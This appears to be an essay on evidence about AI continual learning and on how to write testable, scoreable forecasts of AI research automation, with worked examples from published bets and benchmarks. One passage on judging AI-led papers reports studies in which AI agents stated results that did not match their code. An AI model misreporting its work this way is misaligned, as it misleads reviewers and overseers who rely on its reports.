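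Their method separates learning from prior skill, but it doesn't distinguish learning a skill from remembering a fact. In the radio task, an agent can improve by remembering which transmitters it has seen. That is useful learning, but a saxophonist needs a different kind. They also didn't test any method that updates weights. Their leaderboard includes no people, so a gain of 25.4% doesn't mean that AI learns a quarter as well as a person.

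#### Why low scores can mislead

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is larger and looks more like office work. Each of its 120 tasks is a sequence of five assignments in the same job, such as maintaining a chip design, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks. An agent that failed its first attempt at an assignment learned which broad category of requirements it had missed, but not the specific errors, and could revise its work once. Without the feedback and revision, Claude Opus 5 passed 42.2% of the assignments.

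These numbers measure learning less directly than the benchmark's name suggests, because an agent fails an assignment if it misses any item on a checklist that averages about 27 items. An agent that gets each item right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 0.97²⁷, or 44%, of its assignments even if it forgot nothing. At 99% it would pass 76%. Grading errors compound in the same way. The AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual items, but if its errors were independent, it would agree with them on all 27 items only about 42% of the time.

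The decline over the five assignments is also less dramatic than it looks, because most of it comes from compounding several ordinary failure rates. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 86% of tasks and all five in 23%. Among tasks where it had passed every earlier assignment, it passed 66% of second assignments, 69% of third, 85% of fourth and 70% of fifth. If agents had increasing trouble carrying knowledge forward, these rates would probably keep falling. The remaining tasks may be easier, which would hide some decline.

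*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of experience from earlier tasks would require a separate run with the agent's memory reset before each task. Without that run, neither a skeptic citing the 47.7% nor an optimist citing the successes has proof of how well AI learns. The harness does matter, since the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments with one harness and 16.8% with another. Something outside the models' weights accounts for that difference, though it may not be memory.

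#### Carrying lessons between research tasks

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to AI research. It gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. Unlike the exam, the test compared how each agent did when it kept its conversation, files and results from earlier problems with how it did when it started over each time.

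The measure of how quickly an agent found good solutions was the quality of its best solution so far, averaged over the whole 30 minutes. All five agents did better on this measure with experience. The gain was about 21 points out of 100 for Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and between 3 and 8 points for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4. Experience made little difference to the final solutions of four agents, which changed by less than one point in either direction, while Sonnet 4.6's improved by 7.6 points. Averaged over the agents, the advantage of experience was 24 points a quarter of the way through the 30 minutes and 1.2 points at the end.

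Most of the benefit came from a faster start. Kimi K3 reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. If that solution scored 70 points, having it for an extra 9.2 of the 30 minutes would raise the average by about 21 points, which is Kimi's entire gain. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of a quicker and better first solution, the gain became negative for every agent. Experience helped the agents set up, but there is no sign that it made them better at improving their first solutions.

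In another experiment, the agents' only memory was written lessons from earlier problems, which were either related or unrelated to the current one. Lessons from related problems didn't reliably lead to better final solutions, and very specific lessons could do harm. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, stuck with a weaker type of forecasting model because its notes recommended it. A human researcher who generalizes too much from one success can make the same mistake.

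Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the runs with Sol, its gain in speed varied by up to 7 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. How the results apply to longer research is also unclear. On one sequence of problems, Sol benefited less from experience as the time per problem grew from 15 minutes to an hour, because an agent without experience had more time to catch up. But on the artificial problems, most agents benefited more later in the sequence. A research career involves both longer projects and many more of them, so the first effect would reduce the benefit of experience and the second would increase it.

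### Lack, necessity and duration

The claim that AI learns nothing lasting after training is false if saved text counts as learning, since every agent that Qin and colleagues tested worked faster with its earlier records. But AI probably still can't learn on the job the way a good employee does. The gains are small, agents apply old lessons where they don't belong, and in AI research the records mostly help them start faster. Skeptics who make this narrower claim should compare agents with people on the same sequence of tasks, because the current evidence about people comes mainly from everyday experience.

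The claim that AI must learn continually is weaker for AI research than for other jobs. METR estimates that Anthropic's research accelerated while its chief executive was saying that its agents had fixed weights. This refutes the claim that AI can't speed up research much without updating its weights as it works, but it doesn't show whether AI could take over the research completely without doing so. Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to write whole papers. The agents chose or rejected their main approaches within 14 hours, which suggests that they failed because of poor judgment before poor memory could become a problem. Memory might matter more on projects lasting months.

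An AI company can also learn even if each of its models is frozen. Agents can record what they find, and the company can train the next model on those records. This cycle takes months, while people learn from day to day, but nobody has shown that automated research needs the faster rate. A skeptic who says research requires some way of building on earlier results is right, but written papers already provide one. *Continual Learning Exam* comes close to making continual learning necessary for research by definition. It ranks continual learning in five tiers, each of which includes the ones below it, and puts choosing one's own research problems at the top. Anyone who adopts that ranking can't cite it as evidence that research automation needs continual learning.

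Patel's estimate of the duration hasn't failed, but events can't support it much yet because his date is 2032. His opponents' shorter estimates rest partly on the idea that someone may suddenly find a solution. In a reply that Mowshowitz collected, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described the problem as one that seems real "until one day someone discovers a magic trick". Lindy's Law suggests a longer wait. Catastrophic forgetting has troubled researchers for 37 years, so the rule gives a probability of 37/(37 + 6), or 86%, that it still will in six years. But far more people and money are devoted to the problem now than in 1989, and AI might learn well enough on the job even if nobody solves it.

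Patel added that if the breakthrough doesn't come soon, it could take much longer. He expects that companies won't be able to keep increasing training compute at the same rate after 2030, which would leave better algorithms as the main source of progress. The benchmarks can't settle the matter yet, because each has only one round of published results and no two use the same scale. In the research test, Opus 5 gained less from experience than the older Sonnet 4.6, but it also had less room to improve, so that comparison doesn't show whether newer models learn better. For now, both 2032 and Kokotajlo's 2028 are defensible guesses.

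## Writing a bottleneck forecast that can be tested

Patel and Kokotajlo have forecast different dates for humanlike continual learning, but neither has named a test that the other accepts. In 2032 they could look at the same AI system and disagree about whether it learns on the job as well as a person. Agreeing on a few details before either knows the result would prevent that.

### What to write down

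A forecaster should write down the ability that AI lacks, a test of it, the people whose performance AI has to match, the score that counts as a pass, and a deadline. They should also name a change in AI research that depends on the ability, someone to judge the results, and what they will concede if they are wrong. The table gives an example forecast from an imaginary skeptic who thinks AI can't choose research problems. Its test is a version of Kanke's proposal to give agents and researchers equal budgets for their own ideas.

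| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Ability | Choosing research problems that prove worth the money |
| Test | An agent and a researcher each spend the same computing budget on their own ideas for eight weeks; reviewers who don't know which is which pick the more valuable results |
| Human baseline | 100 researchers with at least five years' experience, each paired with a separate run of the agent |
| Threshold | The agent wins at least 45 of the 100 pairs |
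| Deadline | December 31, 2028 |
| Outcome | By the end of 2030, at least two of five named laboratories have let agents choose most of their research projects for six months |
| Judge | Three people whom both sides choose now, with access to the laboratories' records |
| Concession | "If agents take over the choice of projects while still failing this test, I was wrong that automation needs this ability" |

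The threshold, deadlines and judge form the resolution criterion, the written rule for deciding whether a forecast came true. The threshold is 45 wins rather than 50 because an agent exactly as good as the researchers would fall short of 50 through bad luck 46% of the time. It would reach 45 wins 86% of the time. An agent good enough to win only 35% of such pairs would reach 45 about 2% of the time, so a pass would be strong evidence of the ability.

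Any single threshold can give a misleading verdict. In Kanke's study, four sets of agents tested whether a language model's own errors disrupt its text generation more than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. But three of the proposals had a preset threshold of a 5-percentage-point difference and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 points and failed. Forecasters should therefore publish the score along with the verdict, and say in advance which scores would count as inconclusive.

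Setting several thresholds helps only if they differ enough in difficulty. Planned Obsolescence made separate 2026 forecasts for a coherent film scene of about four minutes and a polished film of at least ten minutes. It then decided that the two were too close in difficulty, because making the scene might be most of the work of making the film.

A good test can also be expensive. At the average cost of an expert run in TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn, runs by 100 researchers would cost more than $900,000, and eight weeks of work would cost far more. A smaller test would cost less, but its result would depend more on chance, so both sides should agree on the size before they see any results.

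### Why a test alone is not enough

A bottleneck claim says that AI needs a certain ability before it can reach a certain outcome, so testing the claim requires observing both. If a skeptic forecasts only a score on a test of the ability, a wrong forecast shows that AI gained the ability sooner than expected, but not whether the ability matters for research. If the skeptic forecasts only that agents won't take over the choice of projects, and they do, nobody can tell whether they needed the ability first.

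The forecaster also has to say how likely the outcome is once AI has the ability. Someone who says only that automation needs good problem selection might think that nothing else is missing, or that ten other things are. If AI then passes the test and nothing changes, they can name another missing ability and claim to have expected it all along. Stating a probability in advance prevents this. A skeptic who gave automation a 15% chance after a pass has already said that something else will probably be in the way, so they aren't retreating if they name it later. They should still list the most likely obstacles at the start, or they will be in the same position as Patel with his unnamed X, Y and Z.

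### Scoring a skeptic and an optimist

In the example, the skeptic gives an 80% chance that agents pass the test by the deadline. The skeptic gives the outcome a 15% chance if they pass and a 1% chance if they don't. An optimist puts the same three chances at 90%, 60% and 20%. Multiplying these numbers gives each forecaster's probability for every combination of results.

| Result | Skeptic | Optimist | Likelihood ratio | Skeptic's log score | Optimist's log score |
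|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, outcome occurs | 0.8 × 0.15 = 12% | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | 4.5 to 1 for the optimist | −2.12 | −0.62 |
| Pass, no outcome | 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% | 1.9 to 1 for the skeptic | −0.39 | −1.02 |
| No pass, outcome occurs | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2% | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | 10 to 1 for the optimist | −6.21 | −3.91 |
| No pass, no outcome | 0.2 × 0.99 = 19.8% | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 2.5 to 1 for the skeptic | −1.62 | −2.53 |

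The likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the actual result. The log score is the natural logarithm of one forecaster's probability for that result. A perfect score is zero, which requires a probability of 1, and the score falls steeply as the probability nears zero. On average, forecasters score best by stating what they really believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

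Log scores also show which part of a forecast went wrong. If agents pass the test and the outcome follows, the skeptic's score of −2.12 is the sum of −0.22 for the test (the logarithm of 0.8) and −1.90 for the outcome (the logarithm of 0.15). Most of the penalty comes from the skeptic's badly wrong forecast of what would happen next, since the forecast of the agents' ability was nearly right.

The test alone would hardly separate these two people, because both expect a pass. A pass favors the optimist by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. The outcome separates them much better. The skeptic gives it an overall probability of 12.2% and the optimist 56%, so its occurrence would favor the optimist by 4.6 to 1. A critic who celebrates a pass is therefore celebrating a result the skeptic also predicted.

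The third row, where agents take over the choice of projects without having passed the test, is the result that could refute the necessity claim. The skeptic gave it a 1 in 500 chance. But because of the gap between the deadlines, agents might fail in 2028, gain the ability in 2029 and take over in 2030, which would fit the skeptic's claim. The judges should therefore give a fresh version of the test to the agents that took over. If those agents clearly fail, automation didn't need the ability, at least as the test measures it. The same check matters in the first row, since agents might have taken over early in 2028 and passed the test only later that year.

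Both forecasters think the third row is unlikely, so the necessity claim will probably go untested, regardless of who scores better. A skeptic who cares most about necessity should choose a harder test that AI is less likely to pass before the outcome occurs.

One forecast won't settle the matter either. On the skeptic's view, the most likely result is a pass without the outcome, which favors the skeptic by only 1.9 to 1. Five independent results of that strength would favor the skeptic by about 24 to 1. This is a reason to make several forecasts about different abilities, some with early deadlines.

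### Choosing the outcome

This skeptic could naturally forecast whether AI will be allowed to choose research projects, because that can't happen while people still choose them all. METR's early 2026 assessment of four leading laboratories, which Kanke cites, found no sign of it. Repeating the assessment with the same questions could show whether this has changed.

Companies could easily disguise who chooses their research projects. A manager might approve every project an agent proposes, so that people officially make all the decisions. A company that wanted publicity could instead announce that agents set its agenda, even though people wrote the list of options. Judges should ask who wrote the list and how often people overrule the agents. If people do make the decisions, that doesn't necessarily mean agents can't, since a company may have other reasons for keeping people in charge.

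Blind review of AI-led papers is easier for outsiders to observe, but a developer who submits enough papers will probably get one accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one in. Developers should therefore register every submission in advance, and the forecast should be about the acceptance rate.

Reviewers may also accept a paper whose results are wrong. Kanke cites studies in which agents reported results that didn't match their code. A reviewer who reads only the text would miss the mismatch. In his own study, Kanke deleted the results that came with each experiment and reran the evaluation on a new machine. Judges could do the same with accepted papers. They shouldn't leave the reviewing to language models, because another study he cites found them strongly biased toward approving research proposals.

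It can also be hard to tell whether AI led the work. Planned Obsolescence considered whether AI had met a forecast about making simple video games, and found several on sale advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected people had done more of the revising than the advertisements implied. For a research paper, the judges would need the full record of what people told the agents. Even a fair acceptance shows only that AI can produce a publishable paper, which a laboratory may not need.

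Measured acceleration comes closest to what most people worry about, but it is a poor test of whether people are still needed. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which could happen even if people still chose every project. A much larger speedup would be more informative. By Amdahl's law, a measured twentyfold speedup from AI alone would imply that the human share had fallen below 5% of the original work, or that people had become faster too.

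The measurement depends on choices that a company or a critic could make to suit themselves. For example, starting from an unusually slow year makes the later acceleration look larger. Forecasters should fix the index, the starting period and the method for removing the effect of extra chips and staff. They should also state who will see the evidence, since Anthropic redacted much of what METR relied on.

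### A bet about benchmarks

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet to people who expected dangerously capable AI within three to seven years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* lists seven milestones, and Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if AI reached two or more of them by January 1, 2026. They offered a second bet with a deadline of January 1, 2030.

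Three milestones were benchmark scores: over 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems; and over 80% on the hardest coding problems in APPS. The others were a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a training run of at least 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion in hardware, a robot that reliably handles the dishes, and a Tesla that drives 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake.

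One person took Barnett and Besiroglu's 2026 bet, staking $500 against their $500. Another took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against their $500. Few skeptics have conceded as clearly or as early as Barnett did in March 2023 and Besiroglu did that December, both more than two years before the first deadline.

Barnett also explained what had gone wrong. When a model made a sudden advance on MATH in 2022, he downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many needed only routine calculation. He had relied on descriptions of the dataset and on the hard examples people tended to share. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and weak model, so it was a poor guide to what newer models could do. Guessing already scores 25% on MMLU. Code could pass the APPS tests without being correct, and the spending milestone required only that an existing trend continue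 for about three and a half more years. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still thought they had judged well.

Anyone who intends to rely on a test can avoid most of these mistakes by attempting some of the questions, checking what score guessing would get, and running the strongest available model on it. Barnett hadn't done this, and he suspected that the many people who declined his bet hadn't either.

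The number of milestones also worked against them. If AI had an independent 23% chance of reaching each of the seven, its chance of reaching at least two would be 50%, so a bettor could doubt every item on the list and still have only an even chance of winning. Advances in AI tend to help with several tasks at once, which would lower that 50% somewhat. A forecaster should estimate the combined chance directly.

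The bet's most important weakness was that none of its terms measured AI's effect on the economy. Barnett didn't believe that high benchmark scores meant transformative AI was near. He wrote in 2022 that there was a "huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and that when a benchmark is beaten, people usually invent a harder one. After he conceded, a commenter argued that he should now accept the three-to-seven-year forecast. Barnett disagreed, saying that his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

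His refusal wasn't goalpost-moving, because he had explained the difference before he lost. But the bet couldn't test his beliefs about the economy. A second part, stating his probability of a given economic change once AI reached the milestones, would have tested those too.

The stakes also made it hard to tell what the bettors thought. Anyone who risks $500 to win $1,500 needs a better than 25% chance of winning to come out ahead on average. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet but took it because he thought his chance was above 25%. Someone who knew only that he had bet against rapid progress might have assumed he was confident. The person on the other side needed a chance above 75%, so people who put short timelines at 30%, like the writer whose essay prompted the bet, could reasonably decline. Some of them also pointed out that money won in 2030 would be worth little if dangerous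 AI had arrived by then. The small number of takers is therefore weak evidence about what people believed.

### A bet about general intelligence

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a broader set of tasks in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. They include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating mathematical proofs into a form software can check. Other tasks are writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

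Marcus and Brundage agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so Marcus would have trouble dismissing them later. They didn't agree on what a smaller number would show. Four of the tasks would challenge the most talented people, and Marcus would win even if AI did one of those four and everything else on the list. Brundage could win without AI making any Nobel-level discovery. Neither result would settle whether AI can automate research.

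Marcus donates $2,000 if he loses and Brundage $20,000. In an ordinary bet, these stakes would make sense for Brundage only if he put his chance of winning above 91%. But each man also promised to donate the same amount if he wins, to a charity he chooses, so we can infer even less about his beliefs from the stakes than we could from Barnett's. It would have been clearer if each had announced a probability. On the prediction site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an 83% chance for Marcus and 17% for Brundage when 54 people had made forecasts.

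The bet is still open, and its judging rules could be hard to apply. A panel chosen by both sides will have "broad discretion" and can take months to decide. It should count a task if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. This is fair to Brundage, because some tasks have no commercial value, but it makes the judges guess about systems that may not exist. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus wrote that no system in 2025 had solved more than four of the tasks "(or maybe any)". The judges may also find it hard to settle the count, since Marcus, one of the bettors, was unsure whether it was zero or as high as four.

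Marcus and Brundage could reduce the problem by judging a few sample systems now and publishing their reasons. They did make one task more precise after a mathematician, Daniel Litt, raised concerns. They had first asked for AI that could translate "arbitrary" proofs. The task now covers only proofs that build on results already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to them with a little extra reading, and it requires success on 20 papers out of 20. This requirement is stricter than it looks, because a system that translates 97% of such papers correctly has only a 54% chance of getting all 20 right.

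Letting an interested party decide would be worse. For dishwashing, Barnett and Besiroglu planned to settle any dispute by asking the lead author of the robot's paper or video whether the robot met the milestone's conditions. That person would know the system well but have an obvious reason to say yes.

### A forecast without a scoring rule

Thane Ruthenis's March 2025 essay *A Bear Case* made a forecast that is detailed but hard to score. It predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that later versions up to GPT-6 would bring useful refinements and "meaningless benchmark jumps". The essay gave no measure of improvement, and the word "meaningless" lets Ruthenis dismiss any benchmark gain. A testable version would name an index of several benchmarks, state the largest gain expected between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and describe something users could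 do with GPT-5 only if the forecast were wrong.

Ruthenis mostly expected AI to have "beaten" FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but allowed that this might take years. It isn't clear what score would count, and the benchmark has changed since the forecast was made in March 2025. Epoch AI added a harder tier in July 2025. In June 2026 it corrected errors affecting 42% of all the problems, and that September it declared the hardest tier saturated. If "beaten" includes that tier, the bearish forecast was too optimistic about the date. But Ruthenis can't fairly be held to questions that didn't exist at the time, and whether AI beat the original ones by the end of 2025 depends on what score counts.

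In the essay, Ruthenis also predicted that reports of AI models producing innovations by themselves would prove misleading or cherry-picked. Ruthenis doubted one such report because the scientists had chosen a problem they already knew to be promising, which was "like 90% of the work". A skeptic who says in 2026 that solving other people's problems isn't enough can therefore point to an objection made before the recent mathematical proofs. But those proofs count against the general prediction, because a formally checked answer to an open question is a real result, even if a person asked the question.

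One reader recorded about 60% confidence in the "rough picture" so that people could evaluate the forecast later, and others gave 70% or 80%. Nobody can compute a log score for these forecasts, because the readers didn't say which parts of the picture had to come true.

Ruthenis returned to the forecast in September 2025, in a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). Ruthenis called rapid progress "indisputable" and still gave about 20% to a group of scenarios in which language models become a transformative technology or worse, but was also "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever". These statements are compatible, because a transformative technology needn't be AGI. But readers can't tell how much surer Ruthenis had become without separate probabilities for AGI from both March and September. In the March essay, Ruthenis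 had also expected the probability of every rival view to "evaporate" by the end of the year, but at least 20% remained with less than four months left.

### Keeping the test usable until the deadline

The test for a forecast can stop working before the forecast's deadline. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR employee admits that one of their forecasts for the end of 2026 was already out of date after February's results. It implied that agents would still fail about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. METR's task collection will soon be saturated. It had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably.

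Forecasters can delay this by choosing a test with plenty of room above human performance. Jaffe and Sherburn required tasks whose best possible score is far above an expert's. A forecast can also name a replacement test in advance, such as "If three models score over 90% before 2028, we'll use the next version, provided its makers publish it before testing any model we plan to count."

Keeping the questions secret makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair, and the test's makers could change them after seeing a result. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the question file on the day of the forecast would partly solve this. Changing even one word would change the fingerprint, so anyone could later confirm that the released questions were the original ones. An independent reviewer should also read the questions, because a fingerprint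 can't show whether they were good.

When the makers of a test correct mistakes in it, both sides should keep the original and corrected scores. They can agree beforehand to judge the forecast by the corrected score, unless the correction affects more than, say, a tenth of the questions. In that case, a judge who hasn't seen the models' answers should decide whether it is still the same test.

The forecast should also cover events unrelated to AI ability. A commenter willing to take the 2030 bet from Barnett and Besiroglu wanted it canceled if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. Another asked whether this had already happened, because OpenAI had spent months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and the first commenter wasn't sure. A usable clause would specify how long a pause has to last, how many laboratories must take part, and whether the pause cancels the forecast or extends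 the deadline.

### Abilities that nobody can measure yet

Skeptics may object that this procedure favors abilities that are easy to test. A reader of *A Bear Case* challenged people who think AI generalizes poorly to build benchmarks that models won't saturate before some crucial innovation, and said that models keep saturating the benchmarks people build to try this. Another replied that this happens because people build benchmarks for tasks whose answers are easy to check, which developers can soon train models to do well on, and rarely use benchmarks for other tasks. The second reader suggested testing AI by having it work on freelance platforms or study for a degree at a remote university. A METR researcher agreed that the reliance on easily checked tasks was a serious limitation of METR's work and wanted to measure things like freelance work, but noted that a degree takes a person years.

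If benchmarks mostly cover abilities that are easy to check, a long list of saturated benchmarks is weaker evidence about the remaining abilities than it seems. An ability such as choosing good research problems may be real even if nobody has measured it.

A skeptic who can't measure an ability such as research taste can still forecast the outcome. For example, a skeptic could say, "I give a 10% chance that agents will be choosing most projects at two leading laboratories by the end of 2030." Checking this forecast doesn't require a test of taste. The forecast wouldn't explain why automation did or didn't happen, but it could turn out to be wrong.

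Both sides can rely on a panel of experts to judge the ability itself if they first agree on who will sit on it, what evidence the members will see, the exact question they will answer and how many votes will decide it. The members should see the work of agents and people without knowing which is which. They should vote before they discuss it, so that one confident member can't sway the rest. Then they can discuss their reasons and vote again, and the panel should publish both votes.

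Panel size matters because individual experts are unreliable. If each member has a 70% chance of being right and they err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of fifteen 95% of the time. Real experts make some of the same mistakes because they read the same papers and follow the same trends, so adding members helps less than these figures suggest. In Baig and colleagues' study of safety proposals, researchers' first opinions agreed barely more often than chance. A panel that divided should report that nobody can yet say whether AI has the ability.

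The Forecasting Research Institute already relies on a later vote of its panel to settle the question about "rapid" AI progress that Mathers and Bouchard argued over. The vote answers a question that no benchmark covers. But the same people forecast the vote and take part in it, so a panelist who predicted little support has a small incentive to vote against the scenario. Separate judges would remove this incentive.

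Experts can also be poor forecasters. The institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to distrust the experts' dates, but less of a reason to distrust their judgment of research, because recognizing good research is easier than predicting when a machine will produce it. It also doesn't show that they are wrong about automation. They may have expected AI to pass the tests later than it did and still be right that passing would change little. To find out, the institute would need to ask each expert how likely automation is if AI has the tested ability, and how likely it is if AI doesn't.
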